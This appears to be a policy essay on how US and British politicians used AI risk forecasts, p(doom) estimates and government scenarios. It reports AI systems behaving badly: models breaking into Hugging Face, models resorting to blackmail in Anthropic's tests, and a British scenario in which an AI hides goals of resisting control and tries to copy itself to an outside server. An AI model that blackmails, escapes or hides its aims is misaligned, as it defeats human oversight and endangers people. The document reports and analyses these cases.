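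The committee seems to have remembered the discussion of competition with China better than the scenarios about rogue AI. Opening another hearing in 2026, Representative André Carson said the 2025 session had made it very clear that "the stakes of the AI competition with China could not be higher", according to his office.

### A forecast loses three years

On 17 September 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, told Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that Elon Musk expected the "singularity" as early as 2026. She asked Hammond to define the singularity and say when he thought it would happen.

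In the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Hammond answered that a singularity could mean any point beyond which the future becomes impossible to predict, or more specifically the point at which AI systems build their own successors. He called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" but thought that something like a singularity would happen within the decade. He leaned towards 2029, the year for which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 1999.

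John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, spoke after only one other member. "Mr. Hammond, you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026," he began, and then asked another witness for her predicted date. Hammond had little chance to correct him. McGuire then turned to Hammond's warning that an energy shortage might hold back even self-improving AI, and used it to argue for drilling, coal and nuclear power.

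Musk's date, like many p(doom) figures, was for an event that people defined differently. By July 2026, some people were asking whether the singularity had already arrived, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One person whom Fortune (2026) interviewed thought it had not, because the models were still trying to finish a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Someone using Hammond's first definition might disagree.

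Mace also asked what worried Hammond most about reaching this point. He said he worried about losing control of the AIs and about powerful capabilities spreading as they became cheaper. Mace took up the second worry and imagined a simultaneous attack on every system and power grid in the world. Hammond gave the smaller example of a pupil hacking the computers of a school where the gym teacher is also the system administrator. Mace mentioned medical records before her time ran out. The conversation had moved from loss of control to data protection in about a minute, partly because of Hammond's own answers.

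Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out an older scenario by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

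Burlison left out the end of Good's sentence, which in the 1965 essay adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Without that condition, the warning reads like a promise. Burlison asked Hammond for recent examples of AI improving itself, and entered into the record an article on AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes its own algorithms. He then compared AI to the tractor, which made each farmer more productive but still needed a farmer. That comparison is hard to reconcile with a machine that outdoes people at everything, including designing machines. Like McGuire, he ended his questions with the need for more electricity.

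Hammond's opening statement did repeat one forecast accurately, with the right speaker and dates. Clark had told the China committee in June that transformative AI might arrive as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027. Witnesses can check the quotations in a prepared text beforehand, which members usually can't do in the middle of their five minutes of questions.

### Members air their fears

In April 2026, some of the same members met AI executives and academics at an Oversight roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a session that "took a turn toward the existential". Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" once people felt the effects of AI. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the panel, imagined Congress failing to act and finding in ten years that "the house is on fire".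 McGuire worried that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the bluntest question, which was whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". At the September hearing, Crane had asked about trade schools, foreign bots and Taiwanese chips, and had called job losses one of his biggest concerns. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, gave the only direct answer in the report, saying "I don't think it's going to kill us". He still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. The report quotes Beall, who had earlier warned the China committee about superintelligence, on the risk that America would lose its competitive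 edge.

The members had no shared scenario and, as far as the report shows, no published one. Many of them worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company was offering only to selected customers because it could apparently break into banks and government agencies. Mythos was a good reason to think about cybersecurity, but it was weaker evidence that AI would bring a revolution or destroy humanity. The discussion produced no particular bill about either possibility. Burlison said that one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

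### *AI 2027* and the rise of the experiment

Neither House transcript from 2025 mentions *AI 2027* or Kokotajlo, although by the June hearing the scenario had been out for more than two months and Vance had said he had read it. Two hearings are too few to show that nobody in Congress has cited it on the record, but they do show that members could discuss its central idea without citing it. Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research, which is how the race in *AI 2027* accelerates, but Burlison's quotation from Good shows that the idea was 60 years old. A question about self-improving AI is therefore not evidence that the questioner has read *AI 2027*.

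Members of Congress mostly cited people, choosing famous ones when they could. Altman and Musk carry weight with listeners who have never heard of a forecasting group, and a single sentence or date fits easily into a five-minute turn.

Hearings now include experiments on real models as well as these imagined futures. Krishnamoorthi used both *The Matrix* and the story of Alex and Kyle on the same morning. Experiments had also come up before 2025. At the first Senate hearing, Hawley read from a paper, then about a month old, which had found that language models could predict the results of opinion surveys if researchers trained them on what particular groups read and watched. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use this to steer voters, and Altman called manipulation one of his greatest concerns. With the blackmail test, the subject changed from what people might do with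 a model to what a model might do by itself.

Whether the blackmail test came up also depended heavily on who was testifying. In June, one witness was from the company that had run it. In September, none was, and nobody mentioned the test even when Mace asked about the dangers ahead. Hammond instead cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months.

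To find out whether citations of experiments are becoming more common, a researcher would have to draw a sample of hearings and have two people classify every citation as an experiment, a forecast, a quotation or fiction. The hearings described here would make a poor sample because they are known for their alarming moments. Other AI hearings have focused on different subjects. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that when Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios testified to the House in January 2026, Democrats attacked the administration's campaign against AI regulation in the states and abroad.

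An experiment like the blackmail test is itself partly an imagined scenario, since the model's behaviour was real but the company, the emails and the affair were made up. A sceptic can say that the model was playing a part in a story, and a worried legislator can answer that companies are giving such models access to real emails. A committee could help resolve this disagreement by asking for the exact instructions, the number of trials and the share that ended in blackmail, and by having a government laboratory repeat the test. These checks are not possible with a film clip or Musk's date, but no member asked for any of them in June 2025.

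## What happened when senators asked experts for their p(doom)?

In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked seventeen experts for their p(doom). Some gave numbers, some refused, and several reportedly said zero. They answered in private because Schumer had decided that committee hearings were a poor way for senators to learn about AI.

### Nine closed forums

Schumer explained his objection in a speech that June. He said senators would not come up with the right policies if they relied on "each member asking questions five minutes at a time" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). Congress had little history of legislating on AI, and even the experts were unsure what legislators should be asking. He also thought hearings were too slow, Axios (2023) reported. He wanted people who disagreed to argue around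 one table while senators listened, though committees would still write the bills. His list of topics included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" from the start.

Nine AI Insight Forums followed between 13 September and 6 December 2023, with more than 150 experts. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first. Schumer ran the series with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They invited every senator, but few came to the eighth forum, which covered doomsday scenarios. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists only two besides the hosts at any part of it, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Five came to the ninth, on national security, later the same day.

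The eighth forum was closed, which may have made the argument franker, but it left no public transcript. The hearing that May was open, so anyone can check how Blumenthal misread Altman's blog post there. For the forum, outsiders have Schumer's opening and closing statements, what participants told reporters, and written statements from sixteen of the seventeen participants. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen of these written statements. One more is linked in the report that the four hosts later published as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

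### Thirty seconds each

The first hour of the forum covered risks and the second covered solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked for a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" that would not cause panic. He said people might see AGI as a "digital god". A minute later, he said he was tired of hearing that AI was the new fire, electricity or nuclear power, and asked for new metaphors.

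He then gave each participant thirty seconds or less to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for AGI. One participant told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal" and that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*). Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but declined to give his own number. Neither Axios nor Miller reports anyone's p(hope).

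Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a p(doom) somewhere in the double digits. The institute is a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He told Miller that he saw little use in a precise figure, because the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all "unacceptably high". In his view, all three lead to the same policy.

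In his much starker written statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) calls human extinction "the most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. He could believe this and still give a fairly low double-digit answer, because the overall figure also includes futures in which people solve alignment first or decide not to build such systems. A senator who heard only the number would not have known about the condition in the written statement. Bourgon asked Congress to help make the safer futures more likely by licensing frontier AI, setting up a registry of advanced chips and forming an international coalition to hold off smarter-than-human AI.

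Stuart Russell rejected the question. "We're not just trying to predict the weather here," he told Miller. He called doom "a decision problem" and said people would decide what happened. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, gives no number either. He calls further development towards AGI with current levels of safety "an unacceptable risk" and wants developers to prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must.

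Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also gave no number. She put her p(doom) for AGI in the same range as for other hypothetical but unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she recalls the fear that the collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might destroy the Earth, though it has run for years without doing so.

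The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists had tested theories about what happens when particles collide and knew that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Nobody has comparable experience with machines more capable than people. Omaar came close to conceding this when she described AI safety research as still nascent in her statement. She did not want senators to ignore the risk, and proposed an institute to define AGI, test for it and plan what to do if somebody built it.

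### The people who said zero

Russell also told Miller that some participants had put their p(doom) at zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest in the matter. He was a little surprised that senators had invited such people to a discussion of extreme risk.

This account comes from one participant in a closed meeting, and Russell was on one side of the argument. Judging by the list of attendees, about six of the seventeen worked for AI companies or invested in them. They included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. The chief executives of both companies had signed the extinction statement in May. Miller does not report what either man answered, and if one of them gave a figure above zero, the match was less exact than Russell remembered. Schumer gave the account some indirect support by telling reporters that some participants were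 less alarmed than he had expected, but he did not name them.

Even a perfect match between people's financial interests and their estimates would not show whether money shaped their beliefs, because someone who already thinks AI is safe is also more likely to invest in it. Financial interest doesn't always favour a low number either. According to people Miller interviewed, participants discussed whether companies like OpenAI were using warnings of doom to obtain rules that would keep out competitors, but quickly dismissed the theory.

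The speakers who said zero probably meant a risk too small to worry about. A literal probability of zero would mean that no evidence could change their minds, because under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) zero stays zero. But a risk "too small to worry about" could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and those are very different risks for a government.

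In a letter published a week later, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, called the chance that a misaligned AI wipes out humanity by accident "vanishingly small" (Ng, 2023). He had tried to trick GPT-4 into starting a pretend nuclear war to cut carbon emissions, but it chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. Ng treated a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon as a separate danger that deserved more study.

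His experiment does little to settle the dispute with Bourgon, who had also written that present-day systems posed no existential threat but worried about later ones. GPT-4's restraint is weak evidence about the models that followed, some of which resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests.

### Why the answers cannot be averaged

Axios describes Schumer's p(doom) as the probability of AGI "being disastrous for humanity". Like most uses of the term, this doesn't specify the event or the date. It also leaves out what governments do in the meantime. Two imaginary experts, Ana and Ben, could therefore both answer "10%" and mean different things.

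- Ana means human extinction by 2100 if governments pass no new AI laws.
- Ben means an AI-assisted disaster that kills at least a million people by 2035, allowing for whatever laws he expects.

Ana's and Ben's answers average 10%, and a senator might wrongly conclude that they agree. Suppose the senator asks both for the chance of human extinction by 2100, allowing for the laws they expect. Ana thinks there is an even chance of strict laws, which would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, so her answer is 6%. Ben thinks that one in a hundred of the disasters in his estimate would kill everyone, which gives a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2035, and he adds 0.1% for the rest of the century. His answer of 0.2% is a thirtieth of Ana's.

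Ana also thinks strict laws would lower the risk by eight percentage points, a figure that would be more useful to a legislator than her p(doom). Experts can answer Russell's objection and still use probabilities by giving one number for each decision Congress might take, although thirty seconds is not long enough to do this properly.

Even a well-defined probability doesn't show how much the expert knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), published by a Georgetown University research centre, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Those sides suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But you have firm evidence for only a one-in-six chance, and it could be as high as four in six if every hidden side has a star. The three answers differ because you don't know what is on the hidden sides, in addition to being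 unsure how the die will fall.

Lohn argues that ignorance of this kind dominates in AI risk. An expert who says 25% might be 25% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another might have almost no evidence, and be 0.1% certain that it will happen, 0.3% certain that it won't, and completely ignorant about the rest. Both report 25% because the ratio between the two certainties is the same. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that it won't.

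Better questions would not remove all the disagreement. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. That gap is hard to explain by wording alone.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, one of whom had taken part in the fourth forum, go further and argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such figures give speculation a false air of precision. They accept that concrete evidence may arrive too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and spend little time on risks such as alien invasion. Their criticism of the numbers is fair, but a government that does nothing also relies on an estimate, usually without stating it. Schumer's round at least made some people state their estimates, though the public never got to examine most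 of them.

### From the forum to the roadmap

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought "we can all agree". The last was that research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk", and that the federal government should help to make it happen quickly. Another was that competition among open-source developers could be a powerful tool for safety. Russell's written statement, however, warned that open-source language models dramatically increase the risks from existing AI. Young was more cautious than Schumer, telling reporters that he saw "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday and wanted a method for measuring them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

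In May 2024, the four hosts published their conclusions in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which includes no p(doom). The senators shortened the forum's title from "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". They mention doomsday once in the introduction, as the last in a list of risks, and once in an appendix that summarises the eighth forum. There they write that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern", with some very optimistic and others quite concerned. Readers cannot tell from this whether participants disagreed over 5% and 10% or over zero and 50%.

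Alignment research, Schumer's own fourth point, doesn't appear by name either. The nearest equivalents are a request for legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities and support for funding the government's new AI Safety Institute. Russell had proposed that developers prove their systems safe, but the senators only encouraged companies to test their models and not release any that fail "industry standards". They did ask committees to work out when the government should require testing before release.

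The senators' report addresses the question behind the p(doom) round in one paragraph of its national security chapter. There, the senators ask "the relevant committees" to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then write a policy to match. This is a better question than Schumer's because it begins with a definition and separates the chance of AGI from the harm it might do. But the senators named no committee and set no deadline.

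They were more specific about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had already written a model bill, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that after a year of listening the leadership had produced no draft legislation.

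The eighth forum, on 6 December, was only one of nine, so its scattered answers may not explain the roadmap's vague wording. Mowshowitz, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, observes that the series spent relatively little time on existential risk. Other critics thought Congress was giving it too much. The podcast hosts Bender and Hanna (2023), in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, complained the same month of an "alarmist fixation" on p(doom) while laws on data privacy were overdue. The roadmap does support a comprehensive privacy law, and it states that support more plainly than any of its proposals on AGI.

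## What did British prime ministers take from their government's own AI scenarios?

British government scientists have written two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030, and prime ministers have made little use of them in their best-known warnings. Rishi Sunak did not name any of the first set of scenarios in his speech of 26 October 2023, although he was presenting the papers that contained them. Andy Burnham warned MPs about self-improving AI on 30 November 2026, five months after the second set came out. He relied on a letter from a government institute and on conversations with the heads of AI companies.

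### Three papers before a summit

In autumn 2023, the week before Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, his government published three papers on AI risk. The discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, covered misuse, loss of control, and harms to society such as job losses and bias. A shorter paper drew on intelligence assessments and looked only as far as 2025. It forecast that AI would mostly make existing threats faster and larger, and discussed how AI might help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons.

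The scenarios were in the remaining paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts considered this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and stop people from switching it off.

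The office was also wary of the people making predictions. Many of those who said AGI was close had a commercial interest in it, and companies need investors to believe their models are powerful. Independent experts generally could not look inside the models to check. The experts the office consulted gave estimates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never come.

### From 32 futures to five

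The office began by choosing five "critical uncertainties", factors that would matter a great deal and that nobody could predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each factor, the office described two plausible extremes for 2030, and the five pairs combine to give 32 possible futures.

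Many of these futures make no sense, so the office checked each factor's extremes against those of the other four, 40 pairs in all. If it had decided, for example, that very weak AI could not also be in use everywhere, it would have removed all eight futures that combine the two. The check left 13 futures, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes the method. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a story for each.

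The experts could choose a far-fetched scenario because it raised problems that the others did not, so their choices did not show which futures they thought were most likely.

The table lists the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) with their published scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means that many people and companies can get the best systems.

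| Factor | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine existing tools into agents that can carry out complex tasks alone. Some agents hijack other people's data and computers to finish a job, and by 2030 terrorist groups are trying to use them to develop bioweapons. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the technology does what its operators want, so it scores 5 for safety, but it causes unemployment, poverty and a public backlash. The Wild West has a large number of moderately capable systems, many of them made for crime. In Knife's Edge, AI has spread quickly through the economy,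 and one system may be so general that nobody can test it for every use. In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than people expected and investors look for the next big thing.

None of these summaries describes an AI takeover. Knife's Edge comes closest to the conditions for one because it combines very capable AI with very wide use, but the office gave it 4 out of 5 for safety.

The scenarios are also gloomier than the office thought the future had to be. It assumed that the British government would do nothing new before 2030, so that departments could add a policy and see what changed. It also deliberately left out any future that was largely benign. The office admitted that it had worked fast to be ready for the summit and might have missed evidence. In the annex, it promised a fuller report "shortly", but it published that report 18 months later, when Sunak was no longer prime minister.

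### What Sunak kept and what he left out

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told the Royal Society that the government's papers gave "a stark warning". He listed chemical and biological weapons first, then terrorism, followed by cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He ended with the risk that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity might lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call superintelligence.

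He then read out the whole extinction statement, as other leaders did around that time, and immediately tried to calm his listeners. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen.

Sunak fairly summarized what the scientists had written about existential risk, keeping both the possibility and the doubt. Blumenthal had summarized Altman's blog post much less fairly that May. But Sunak left out the three things an AI system would have to do before it could threaten humanity, which are the most useful part of the passage for anyone deciding what to guard against.

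Sunak's larger omission was job losses. The discussion paper covered disruption to the labour market, and the Government Office for Science had devoted a scenario to it, but Sunak spoke only of the jobs AI would create. He also didn't mention open-source models, which cause the problems in Unpredictable Advanced AI, or the power a few companies hold in Knife's Edge. The dangers he listed mostly come from criminals, terrorists or AI that escapes human control. Voters are likely to agree that the government should protect them from these, but a prime minister who warns about job losses has to say who will pay for them.

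Sunak relied most on the AI industry's own warnings. When "so many of the biggest developers" warn of these risks, he said, leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously. But in the annex, the scientists had just told ministers that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what people in the industry said. They were mainly concerned about boasts about AGI, though a warning of extinction can also serve as a boast. Sunak would have had stronger evidence if he had cited the academics who signed the statement, many of whom had no AI model to sell.

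Sunak then said Britain would "not rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write laws for something that "we don't yet fully understand". The government's scientists had written the scenarios to help with this problem. An official can check how a draft law would work in each of the five scenarios and keep the parts that help in most of them. The office had also reported that most of its experts thought policy intervention would be needed.

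Sunak instead announced an AI Safety Institute to test what new models could do. This was sensible when so little was known, because testing would be useful in almost all of the five scenarios and little would be lost if AI turned out to disappoint. But the institute depended on companies choosing to give it access, and testing would not help an accountant who had lost their job to AI.

There is no record of why Sunak left out the scenarios. He may have thought five scenarios without probabilities would take too long to explain, while the extinction statement took a few seconds to read. A scenario called AI Disappoints would also have been awkward to mention a week before a world summit on the dangers of AI.

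### Loss of control at Bletchley

Critics thought the summit focused on the wrong dangers. Two days before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". They wanted governments to help people who were already losing jobs or loans because of algorithms, and objected that AI companies had more say at the summit than workers did. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar argument in London on the opening day. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

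The unions had a stronger case against Sunak's speech than against his government's scientists, who had described a future in which AI obeys its operators but still makes many people poorer.

One round table on the first day was about loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, also covered the subject, but in much milder language than Sunak had used. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" beside deliberate misuse. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and the declaration was not binding.

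The vagueness probably helped get both the United States and China to sign, since one of them might have refused a text that predicted superintelligence. Sunak had said beforehand that he wanted a first international statement about the nature of the risks and an expert panel like the one on climate change, and he got versions of both. Bengio agreed to lead a report on the state of the science.

### The 2026 update

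In June 2026, the Government Office for Science replaced all five scenarios with new ones, arranged by how fast AI improves. It worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and with Sunak's institute, which the government had renamed the AI Security Institute. The office kept its old uncertainties, gave some of them new names, and added a sixth, the loss of jobs, because a country can use AI a great deal without replacing many workers.

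- Slow Burn: progress slows after 2028, the AI market falls, and most harms stay contained.
- Open Frontier: progress slows, but freely available models catch up with the best private ones, and attackers benefit more than defenders.
- Augmented Growth: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, and allied countries agree on safety standards.
- Transformation Economy: AI is equally capable but replaces workers on a large scale, and only half of them find new employment.
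- Take-Off: from 2029, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system secretly has goals of its own.

Even the slow scenarios now include very capable AI. In Slow Burn, AI systems write nearly all code but still struggle to produce new ideas. The office explained the change partly by the growing length of software tasks that leading models could finish about half the time. METR measured an increase from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

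Take-Off describes a loss of control, which was missing from the 2023 summaries. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. The United States puts its leading companies into a partnership with the government, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety. During training, the leading system picks up a goal of resisting human control, and its developers don't notice. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its operators dismiss the concern and give it control of critical systems. The office wrote that by 2040 such systems could take extreme measures to keep or gain power, and that in the most extreme case this could threaten humanity's existence.

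Much of this also appears in *AI 2027*, including the race with China, the leak and the officials who carry on regardless. These ideas were common among AI researchers by then, so the resemblance doesn't show that the office copied the story. The British version also stops earlier. In 2030, its AI could do terrible harm but has not yet done so.

The office's findings on existential risk became starker as well. In 2023 it said that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat and that many experts thought one highly unlikely. A key finding in 2026 is that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". "Could" means nearly the same as "cannot be ruled out", but the new finding does not mention that many experts disagree, and it makes the outcome depend on what governments do.

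The office declined to estimate how likely any of the scenarios was, and argued that calculating probabilities cannot remove uncertainty this deep. A department can look for policies that work in all five futures without probabilities, but some policies help in only one. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. It is worth buying only if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%, so a minister deciding whether to buy it would need a probability estimate from another source.

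There is little public evidence of how departments have used the scenarios. According to the office, officials across government have used the earlier set to test policies, and it remains "in regular demand". In those statements, the office doesn't name a department, a policy or a decision that changed as a result. The office also produced the scenarios and wants officials to adopt the new set as a shared baseline. Unpublished files may well contain good examples, but without seeing at least one, an outsider can't tell whether the scenarios have altered British policy or have mainly supplied material for workshops.

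### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Shortly before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By September 2026, Burnham was promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027.

He gave his warning on 30 November when questioned by the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up mostly of the chairs of other committees. The Labour MP Liam Byrne asked about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham replied by reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quotes the institute's belief that "AI capabilities could advance faster than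 the ability to oversee and control them", along with its qualification that it remained "highly uncertain" about this.

Like Sunak, Burnham reassured people almost at once, saying he did not want to alarm anybody or "create a sense that all is doom". He credited Sunak with setting up the institute, and reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks in November had outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. One recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

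The written version expressed less uncertainty. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham says that as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves, "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The institute had said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check on developers. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards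 before the G20 met in Miami.

Neither Burnham's answer to Byrne nor his office's announcement mentions the scenarios. He told the committee that his intervention had come from the institute, people at the AI companies and other leaders. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier.

The announcement describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which suggests that whoever wrote it did not have the update in mind. In June, the government's own scientists had published Take-Off, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and sets off rapid self-improvement, with the results arriving in 2029. Burnham could fairly have said that events were running ahead of that scenario. But *AI 2027* had set the same development in 2027, and its writers found in 2026 that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in their story.

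The update may have reached Burnham indirectly. The institute had helped to write the update, and the staff who briefed him could have drawn on the same work. They also had other reasons to worry about self-improving AI, including what the companies were telling them, and campaign groups had been briefing parliamentarians on superintelligence. The simplest reading is that the letter moved Burnham and the scenarios were, at most, an indirect influence.

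The letter also contains an answer to Sunak's question about how to make laws for something nobody fully understands. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that the institute told the prime minister that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, a government that waits until it understands the danger will act too late. Even so, Burnham announced no new law for the companies that build the most advanced models. He asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

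Burnham's announcement, like Sunak's speech, leaves out the unemployment that government scientists had described in their scenarios. It promises "good jobs", though both Transformation Economy and Take-Off include unemployment.

The update could have been more useful to Burnham as a test of his compact than as a source of warnings. In Augmented Growth, something like the compact partly succeeds. Dangerous incidents lead the EU, the United States, Britain and other allies to adopt shared safety standards, and AI becomes much safer. But other countries comply only in part, nobody can reliably verify compliance, and suspicion grows that some are evading the rules. The G20 includes China and Russia as well as Britain's allies. Burnham's guardrails provide for independent experts to check on developers, but they do not specify how one country would check on another.

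## What happened to the extinction statement when world leaders quoted it?

Other leaders had used the extinction statement before Sunak. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, paraphrased it in June 2023 and turned it into a claim about how large the danger is. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full that September, shortly before offering AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. All three took the warning seriously in public but attached very different policies to it. The statement is so short that none of those policies contradicts it.

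### Why so many people could sign

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls for making extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a claim about how hard governments should try to reduce the danger, not how big it is. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people and another has a 10% chance of killing 800 million. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases, so a government might give the two equal priority, although the second is ten times as likely. Priority also depends on whether anybody knows how to reduce a danger and how much money is already being spent on reducing it.

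The statement gives no probability, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside one who put it at 50%. They didn't have to agree on a date, a cause or a remedy either. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

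Proposing a policy can deter some people from signing, as an open letter two months before the extinction statement shows. More than 1,000 people had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the extinction statement, which is hardly more nuanced, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out. But the statement doesn't ask anyone to pause. More than 350 people had signed it by the day it appeared.

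Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the statement and regretted it within two days. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought he was putting AI "in the same bucket" as something to take seriously without panicking. Most of the other signatories presumably took the word "extinction" into account, but a leader who says that hundreds of experts have warned of extinction is still including Schneier in that number.

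### Three leaders, three policies

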